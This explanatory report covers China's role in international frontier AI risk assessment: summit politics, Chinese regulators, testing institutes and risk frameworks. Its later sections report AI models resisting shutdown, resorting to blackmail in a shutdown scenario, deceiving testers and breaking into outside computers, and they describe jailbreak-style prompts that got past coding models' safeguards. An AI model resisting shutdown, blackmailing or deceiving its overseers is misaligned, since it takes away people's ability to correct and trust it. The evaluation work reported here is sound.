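# Bringing Chinese government and research bodies into international frontier AI risk assessment

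## What is international frontier AI risk assessment, and why does China's part in it matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing code, answering chemistry questions and translating a contract. Frontier AI risk assessment means finding out what severe harm these models could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether it passes an agreed limit. AI companies, research institutes and governments all do some of this work, and since 2023 some governments have done part of it jointly. China takes part in only some of these joint efforts, although Chinese companies build several of the strongest models outside the United States.

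In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the frontier moves as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was among the most advanced at the time, scores about 126 on the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests of AI models into one number. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 158. An assessment of one generation is a poor guide to the next, so assessors have to keep repeating the work.

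### The stages of an assessment

When a model may help attackers find flaws in software, assessors begin by describing who would attack, what they would want, and at which step the model would help them. One threat arises because software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In that interval, anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw behind it and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a machine. Few attackers have the expertise to do this, and the worry is that a model could supply it.

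The next step is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. The testers might give it the published fixes and an isolated copy of the old software, then count the working exploits and add up the cost. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* summarised a test of this kind in October 2026. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Assessors also want to know what the same attacker could have done with older tools, since only the difference counts as the model's contribution. The second International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey that governments commissioned after Bletchley, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice during testing (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

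The third stage tests the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse requests for exploits, and can also monitor for suspicious accounts and block them. Testers try to get round these defences and record how long it takes. Two models that are equally good at finding flaws can pose quite different risks if testers get past one model's safeguards in minutes but need weeks for the other's.

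Assessors then estimate likelihood and severity, relying heavily on judgement. For the browser example, they would ask how many groups have the motive and the $1,000, how long users stay exposed, and what an intruder could reach from their machines.

Last, they compare the estimate with a risk threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer or a government must take further precautions or stop. The strictest kind is called a "red line." Suppose a company must restrict access once its model can attack well-defended, widely used software without expert help. Whether the Firefox result crosses that threshold depends on details such as how much guidance the testers gave, and on who set the threshold and how much harm they were willing to accept. Two governments can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model requires further precautions.

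### How countries do this together

The least demanding form of joint work is summarising published evidence, which doesn't require anyone to share secrets. Scientists from many countries read the existing studies and write down what the studies establish. In the running example, they would cite the Firefox test and explain how far to trust it.

Testing models together requires more cooperation. In joint testing, institutes from two or more countries run one test as a team. In parallel testing, each runs the same agreed test separately and they compare results. Both require agreement on what to measure, and the institutes may have to show each other the test itself. Sharing tests on software flaws is sensitive because people could use a good set of problems and solutions to learn how to break into computers.

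Governments can also exchange information directly. One might warn another, before the public knows, that a certain model writes working exploits or that criminals have started to use it. This can be the most useful form of cooperation in an emergency, but it requires the most trust because anyone who learns of a weakness could exploit it.

Diplomats classify the meetings where this happens by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks involve only private experts. Officials can commit their governments, while private experts can speak more freely and try out ideas that no ministry has approved. The line between officials and private experts is less clear in China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy,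 reports that in a group of leading Chinese AI research institutions, some are under ministries and all are subject to state supervision.

### One word for safety and security

Translation is also a problem in these meetings, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in this field often use "safety" for harm from a system that malfunctions or escapes control, and "security" for protection against attackers. They are not consistent either, and Britain's AI Safety Institute now calls itself the AI Security Institute. In Chinese, the terms for national security, cybersecurity and AI safety all contain *anquan*. DigiChina explains that the word also carries political weight, because Xi Jinping regularly calls for a balance between development and *anquan*, and that Chinese policy thinkers were writing about AI *anquan* by 2018, before today's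 AI safety community had taken shape.

Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar who sat on the United Nations' AI advisory body, used the term broadly in *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), an interview with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. She said that security had always been a key word in China's AI law, and listed statutes on data security, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Few foreign specialists would count all of these subjects as frontier risks. A Chinese and a British official who both say they take AI *anquan* seriously may therefore have different harms in mind, and a reader of Chinese documents has to check each time whether the subject is loss of control (people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop an AI system), computer intrusion or forbidden content.

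### Open-weight models

China matters to this subject in large part because its companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are available for download. Anyone with enough hardware can run, test or alter these models. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), users can adapt them to their needs and collaborate more easily, but can also strip out the guardrails. Removing the guardrails makes the third stage of an assessment much less useful. The developer also can't take the model back after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in July 2026 that open release of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

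How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on the measure. On general capability, Epoch AI put the average lag from January to late May 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had estimated around three months in October 2025, so the general gap has not obviously narrowed. Epoch AI measured a longer lag on cyber skills, six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the best of the open-weight models. AISI's range for cyber skills is four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two organisations use different tests, but both put the cyber gap well under a year.

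The lag gives assessors a warning period. If a closed American model shows a new skill at finding software flaws in January, defenders should expect to see the same skill in a freely downloadable model, quite possibly a Chinese one, between May and August.

### The Bletchley summit and the dispute over inviting China

The present arrangements go back to the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023, which Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had announced in June. Global Times, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, described an early dispute between Britain and Japan over inviting China, which Britain was keen to do. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a technology investor, relayed reports that the United States and the European Union also objected.

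Some British politicians also opposed the invitation. When the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed it in September, news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had already argued, HuffPost UK reported, that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it made Britain look weak. Cleverly answered that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it left out one of the leading AI nations. A week before the summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. In her letter, which HuffPost UK covered in *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China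 to abide by anything agreed".

The critics could point to the government's own record. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Britain had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network and had joined allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email system. It was unclear until the last days whether China would come. It had accepted, but the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips in mid-October.

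China sent a delegation of academics to the UK summit, led by Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Wu spoke at the opening session. The delegation asked for a larger role for developing countries in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Wu also defended the open release of models and every nation's right to develop AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that he took the point about every nation's right to develop AI as an allusion to the chip controls.

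The Bletchley Declaration, which China joined, commits its signatories to little that anyone could check. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies in their own countries, and support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration sets no risk threshold, does not require testing, and lets each country classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

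On the second day the participants divided the practical work, and this division has mattered more than the declaration. All the countries represented, including China, backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited it to summarising existing research, without policy recommendations. A smaller group agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. Its statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. Sunak (2023) said in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that "the whole international community" had agreed on the report and "like-minded governments" on the testing.

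It is unclear whether China was excluded from the testing agreement or chose not to join. Its science ministry said Wu attended the second day's senior meeting, though he appeared in neither the official photograph nor Britain's list of participants. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* also reports that the ministry would not explain why China did not back the agreement. The day before, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that China's presence might not be appropriate. China was also not among the ten founding members that launched a network of national AI safety institutes a year later. In February 2025, it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to those institutes.

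### The case for and against including China

Supporters of including China argue that an assessment covering only American products would miss a good part of what attackers can use. China produced 24.2 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2024, a figure that Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, takes from the second International AI Safety Report, and people everywhere can download the open-weight ones. Yet the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly leave out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Foreign institutes can download a Chinese model and test it themselves, as Epoch AI and AISI have done, but they cannot see a model before its release or the misuse that Chinese companies observe on their own services. Zhang, in her Global Times interview,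 added that a model's risks vary with the language of its users, which gives Chinese testers something to contribute. On legitimacy, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* argues that no set of rules is global without Beijing's signature, and that exclusion would do nothing to slow Chinese AI. To those who think the rivalry is too deep for cooperation, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied, in Henshall's article, that Washington and Moscow agreed on nuclear non-proliferation in 1968 while on bad terms.

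Opponents worry first that sensitive information would leak. Testers who explain how they measured a model's skill at finding software flaws also reveal, to some degree, how to get that skill out of it, and Britain and its allies have publicly accused Chinese state-backed hackers of major intrusions. Tests on biological weapons raise the same concern. A second objection is that Beijing could use talks to hide other aims. Drexel suggested to Henshall that taking part in safety discussions might at least give China more time for its own AI development. He also said American diplomats commonly complain that they try to keep shared problems such as climate or space debris separate from the rivalry, but China keeps subordinating those problems to it. Truss objected that China would sign and not comply. Finally, adding participants may weaken the agreed text, because everyone has to accept the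 wording. Air Street Press argued before Bletchley that democracies had little to gain from bringing in a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions when they had not yet settled many of the questions among themselves.

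## Which Chinese bodies assess frontier AI risk, and what authority does each have?

In Britain, one institute, AISI, tests the most capable models and deals with its counterparts abroad. In China, research institutes do the more advanced testing, regulators can make companies comply, and diplomats conduct the official talks. A government that decides to include China in its risk assessments therefore has to work out which body to approach. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing, concludes that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risk.

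### Regulators and planners

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI companies. Its filing and registration system is the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services and requires large language model developers to undergo security assessments. CAC also writes binding rules, often with other agencies. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

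That connection helps explain what CAC looks for. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess their services mainly to keep out politically sensitive content (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*). Around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, people close to the regulators still described "safety" to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues as security and information control, with comparatively little attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Priorities may be shifting, since Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. For now, CAC clearance is good evidence that a model has passed content checks but weak evidence about how much it could help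 an attacker.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. It is relevant to AI risk assessment mostly because of two research bodies under it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tests AI models, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) does research for the government and supports industry associations. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and its vice ministers have represented China at several of the international AI summits. In 2021 the ministry published ethical norms that call for AI to remain under human control at all times, so official concern about control predates the 2023 Bletchley summit.

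The Ministry of Public Security polices cybercrime and regulates how companies protect their networks, while the Ministry of State Security covers intelligence and threats to the state. Both have strong cyber expertise, but Asia Society saw no sign that Chinese testing institutes have links with police cyber units that would let them test models under classified conditions.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has gained influence over AI policy, but it focuses on data centres, chips and investment and has little technical capacity to judge a model's risks.

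China has no comprehensive AI law that makes any of these agencies responsible for frontier risk. AI Safety in China reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law that would require developers to monitor for catastrophic risks, but it is unclear whether the government will adopt anything like it.

### The foreign ministry

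The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks. Its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side at the first US-China government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, although the ministry also has a Department of Arms Control. Asia Society suggests that the department Beijing chooses for later talks will indicate whether it sees AI as a bilateral issue or an arms control issue.

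The foreign ministry doesn't have the technical staff, rank or budget to direct CAC, MIIT or the NDRC, and it depends heavily on outside experts, particularly at Tsinghua University. The commerce ministry has more leverage of its own through export controls, but the NDRC can step in on sensitive cases. If a Chinese diplomat agreed that certain models should be tested, another agency would have to make the companies comply.

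### Standards: TC260 and its AI working group

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the documents that set out what Chinese developers and testers should check. TC260 and CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, issue the AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC's guidance. The framework is a voluntary guide to AI risks. Its first version appeared in September 2024 and its third in September 2026.

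On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group devoted to AI safety, called WG9. Until then a group for emerging technologies had handled the subject alongside others such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9, and its four vice-chairs come from bodies with quite different jobs, as AI Safety in China sets out:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT
- Wei Kai, from CAICT
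- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

In WG9, the heads of the main testing programmes now work on standards with people from the emergency response and police systems. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later dealt more with everyday products: grading the security of AI applications, companion services, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), guardrails and data protection. WG9 may well write standards for catastrophic risks, but it is not clear that they will come first.

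### Testing and research institutes

CAICT tests AI models and has close ties to industry. It has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, and 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the alliance's safety commitments in December 2024. In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Participation in the evaluations appears to be voluntary, since ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register. CAICT has published its results without naming the models, which makes them less useful to foreign assessors who want to know what a particular model can do.

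The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, is perhaps the most technically capable. Paul Triolo, who wrote the safety passage in the report by Graylin and colleagues, says this is because it trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which should make it easier for the two institutes to compare methods. But the laboratory would be judging competitors of its own models. Triolo also found little public evidence that it can demand models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

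The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research organisation, contributes through its Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi is a professor. Zeng, who sat on the United Nations' AI advisory body, also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), roughly a city-level counterpart to a national AI safety institute. Beijing-AISI appears to evaluate Chinese models, and Zeng's group has developed its own set of tests for advanced risks. DigiChina dates the institute's launch to September 2024, and Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reported at the time that it hosted Britain's AISI for a meeting that October, so Asia Society's founding date of February 2025 must be too late.

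The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develops advanced models with government backing and runs an annual conference where Chinese and foreign researchers discuss AI safety. Singapore has worked with it on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Working with BAAI is harder for American institutions because in March 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer with listed organisations. Non-commercial contact is still legal, but AI Frontiers notes that the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American tester, for example, might not know whether they could share test code.

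Researchers at Tsinghua University do some testing and have unusually good access to officials. Xue Lan leads the university's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao heads an institute that develops automated evaluations of frontier models. Singer and colleagues observe that new policy ideas often reach China's leadership mainly through academics. These academics can recommend that a regulator look at a model, but they cannot order a company to hand it over.

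Concordia AI is independent and has no regulatory power. It organises Track 2 meetings and runs its own model tests, and in July 2026 it launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Much of what foreign readers know about Chinese AI safety work, including the membership of WG9, comes from its English-language newsletter. This makes Concordia AI an efficient first contact, but a foreign institute that relied on it alone would see the Chinese system largely from the viewpoint of people who want more attention paid to frontier risks.

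### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, some Chinese experts began considering a Chinese counterpart. Several speakers backed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024. In July the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also covered public safety threats such as pandemics. Institutes whose names suggested this role appeared in Shanghai and Beijing, and by autumn there were rumours of a national one. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an announcement.

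The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted publicly on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue chaired the meeting and said the association was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent the country in dealings with other countries' institutes. The organisers' account of the event is the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

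Eight institutions founded the China AI Safety and Development Association: Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and CCID. Unlike the other founders, CCID has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues guess that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or may speak for economic development among members more concerned with safety. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the similar body in Shanghai is a founder. The association's Chinese name uses the word "network" instead of "association" and puts development before safety.

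CnAISDA itself does not test models, although several of its members do. Its main job is to give foreign institutes someone to talk to.

**Government backing.** The organisers wrote that Chinese research institutions had set up the association with the government's support, and Fu said much the same in a newspaper article that month. Both are interested parties. According to AI Frontiers, an NDRC official has also publicly confirmed the government's backing, which is better evidence. These statements don't establish which ministry the association answers to, or whether it can commit the government to anything.

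In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, and its website existed only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers described the same lack of resources at CnAISDA after that summer's World AI Conference. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) still presents CnAISDA as a collaborative network of the same eight founders and gives no figures for staff or money. CnAISDA held an international workshop in Shanghai in July 2026 with four co-hosts, three of them at Tsinghua. It may have used staff borrowed from its members, but it could equally have acquired a small office of its own.

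Rivalry between institutes is probably a large part of why the body is a network. Three months before its launch, Elmgren and Guest described Beijing and Shanghai institutes as competing for promotion to national status, and suspected similar manoeuvring within the party and state. A coalition spared the government from choosing among them. The list of founders is consistent with this explanation, since it includes established institutions from both cities but neither of the two new contenders.

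Outside analysts have inferred other reasons for China's use of a network, and more than one may be correct. Singer and colleagues argue that it allowed China to join the international discussion without imposing binding safety requirements on its own companies. Canada, France and India had also set a precedent by building their counterparts from existing institutions. Triolo adds that Beijing governs semiconductors and quantum technology in much the same way, through overlapping bodies.

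Elmgren and Guest also suggested two reasons for the delay. Copying a British and American model would look bad for a country that wants to lead in AI governance, and China would be embarrassed if it created an institute to join a group and then was not invited.

### How a test result could reach a regulator

If the Shanghai AI Laboratory discovered that a new Chinese model could write working exploits for widely used software, the finding could reach CAC in several ways. However, the documentation of each route mostly covers who works with whom.

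The shortest path for an alarming result to reach CAC is probably through Zhou Bowen. He directs the laboratory and chairs WG9, one of his WG9 vice-chairs is a CNCERT official, and CAC works with CNCERT on security matters. These links are documented, but it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that Zhou would pass on such a result and that CNCERT would take it to CAC.

WG9 could also turn the finding into a standard requiring developers to test for the same skill in future, though this is slower and less certain. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that an initial draft of an earlier TC260 document on testing generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as biological weapons and deception by AI systems. When TC260 began to convert the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft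 of the standard left those risks out.

If CAICT had made the discovery, its documented line of authority would lead to MIIT, and someone would then have to pass the result to CAC. Xue and his colleagues have the access to raise it with the State Council instead, but there is no public record of a particular test result reaching it that way.

Technical warnings can move between Chinese agencies within weeks, as happened with OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. AI Safety in China documents the sequence. In February 2026, MIIT's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions of the program. CNCERT warned in mid-March that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance a week later. TC260 then produced a draft guide to using the program safely. But OpenClaw was already in wide use and its faults were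 ordinary security problems, so the episode is weak evidence of whether officials would delay a commercially important model because of harm it might enable.

The least certain step is how CAC would respond to the finding. CAC can require a security assessment, but nothing public shows that a bad result on a frontier risk test would block approval, as Triolo observed about the laboratory. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, also argue that China lacks adequate means of assessing the risks of open-weight models or tracking their spread, and have proposed a permanent centre to do this. The laboratory's warning about an open-weight model might therefore arrive after people around the world had downloaded it.

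### Which body to approach

Before CnAISDA existed, IAPS recommended CAICT for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, TC260 for standards, and Tsinghua and BAAI for international cooperation. Those recommendations are still sound. The table adds the bodies that have emerged or become more important since then, and the government agencies a partner would need for anything binding.

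| Purpose | Body to approach | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open official talks | Foreign ministry | Authority to speak for China | Cannot direct the regulators or test models |
| Make first contact as an AI safety institute | CnAISDA, through Tsinghua | A recognised counterpart with access to eight institutions | Does no testing; its resources and exact official status are unclear |
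| Compare technical tests of frontier models | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Strong engineering and familiarity with British testing software | Develops models itself; no known power to demand access |
| Learn how Chinese companies' products perform | CAICT | Regular test rounds and close links with industry | Has published results without naming models |
| Align testing standards | TC260's WG9 | Testers, police researchers and emergency responders in one group | Early priorities favour everyday applications |
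| Discuss loss of control and other extreme risks | Beijing-AISI | Research on these risks and previous contact with Britain's AISI | A city-level body outside CnAISDA's founding group |
| Work with a leading research developer | BAAI | Experience of red-teaming with Singapore | On the US Entity List |
| Report an urgent security flaw | CNCERT | Public warnings and a working link to CAC | Focuses on cybersecurity in general |
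| Arrange unofficial expert meetings | Concordia AI or Tsinghua | Established contacts in China and abroad | Cannot commit the government |
| Seek a binding rule on models in China | CAC, probably through the foreign ministry | Power over AI services and their developers | Less suited to foreign engagement, as Elmgren and Guest note |

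## How do Chinese bodies measure and rank frontier AI risks, and where do they agree with foreign assessors?

Chinese bodies disagree about which frontier AI risks should come first. CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, put loss of control fairly low in a ranking it published in November 2025. Ten months later TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, described current models that had refused to shut down, deceived their testers and broken into outside computers. Both positions have support in foreign research, partly because the two bodies mean different things by "loss of control".

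### How CAICT ranks risks

In a 58-page report on AI safety, which AI Safety in China summarised, CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the underlying technology is. Risks that are serious, likely, and already present in current systems get high priority, though CAICT gives no specific examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are common and involve mature technology but do fairly little harm. Uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage get the lowest priority, as do risks with limited reach even online.

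CAICT rates loss of control as a medium-low risk, one step below the chatbot leaks. It is considering artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and the possibility that such systems become self-aware. It rates the severity as very high, but the near-term likelihood and technological maturity as low.

This order looks odd if risk is measured as probability multiplied by harm, since a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a near-certain minor one. The choice of variables explains much of it. Likelihood and maturity both depend on how close a risk is, so a distant risk scores low on both, however bad it would be. Ranking risks this way makes some sense for companies deciding what to fix this year, but less for a government, which may need years to prepare. CAICT does call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation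 for loss of control.

The ranking also provides little information about today's models. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from January, treats control as a current engineering problem. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of a scenario where it faced shutdown. These were artificial test situations, but they involved existing models, so "low maturity" hardly describes them.

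The November report did not include CBRN misuse. AI Safety in China found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of CBRN risks. CAICT's January report may partly explain the omission. It says companies struggle to calculate the probability of events such as someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons, which makes these risks hard to place in a ranking that depends on likelihood.

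### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT has much more data on cyber misuse. Along with the November report, it published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It worried that such models could make cyberattacks autonomous and very large.

CAICT asked the models to write programs from descriptions in words (text-to-code), rewrite existing code (code-to-code) and explain code (code-to-text). It looked for both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. To build its code test set, CAICT made risky samples from fragments of open-source projects and added prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 methods of attack.

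CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The text-to-code results were the most worrying. Non-experts obtained functional attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm without modification. If both percentages have the same base, about seven in ten of the working attack programs needed editing before they could cause real harm.

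The safeguards were also weak. Models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced prompt attacks and 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT judged the code-to-text tasks less open to misuse, although the models made errors on them too.

These numbers are good evidence that the safeguards often fail, but weaker evidence of how much the models would help an attacker. Plenty of malware is already available online, and the published percentages don't measure what the same non-experts could have done without a model or whether the code would get past a network's defenses.

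Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested that directly with PACEbench, which AI Safety in China covered in the same issue. The benchmark places a model in a network of several machines without identifying the vulnerable ones, and requires it to combine several exploits and face real defences. The seven frontier models they tested completed some simple tasks involving a single flaw, did much worse on larger networks, and never got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks.

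CAICT's warning and PACEbench's more reassuring finding can both be right, because a model can readily write attack code for a beginner and still be unable to run an intrusion from start to finish. But PACEbench's finding became less reassuring within a year, when GLM-5.3, from one of the three companies in CAICT's test, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits.

### Thresholds and a running index

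The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, specifies when a developer should stop, unlike CAICT's ranking and risk ratings. It sets two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it should add safeguards and restrict deployment. Past the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

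Assessors rank a model's risk by what the model can do, where the developer will deploy it, and who or what could cause the harm. For example, a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens is more dangerous on a public website than in a closed laboratory.

The laboratory's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for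 biological and chemical risks, and said they would need more detailed work on how an attacker might use the models.

The risk areas are close to those a British or American assessor would test, and the red line requires the same kind of response as Western companies' strictest thresholds. But the framework is voluntary, and the results are for models from mid-2025. The cyber offence finding in particular is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

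Concordia AI tries to keep up with new releases through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform scores each model on capability (how well it does dangerous tasks) and safety (how well it refuses harmful requests or behaves safely). A risk index combines the two scores, so a company's index can rise even as its safeguards improve, if its models' capabilities grow faster.

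The 2026 editions show why the parts matter as well as the total. In May, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after the move to version 2.0, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests or the formula may account for some of that rise. The May finding is easier to interpret, and it fits poorly with CAICT's ranking, because Concordia AI found no progress on loss of control, which CAICT had told companies could wait.

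### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks and matches them with countermeasures. It sorts the risks into three types: inherent, which come from the model and its data; application, which come from use or misuse; and derivative, which are wider effects on society. The framework isn't binding, so its value as evidence depends on its intended audience. A text meant for foreign diplomats might mention catastrophic risks just to make a good impression.

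*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had also drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry out that version, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. However, TC260 also published an English translation and presented the framework as part of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests that it had foreign readers in mind too.

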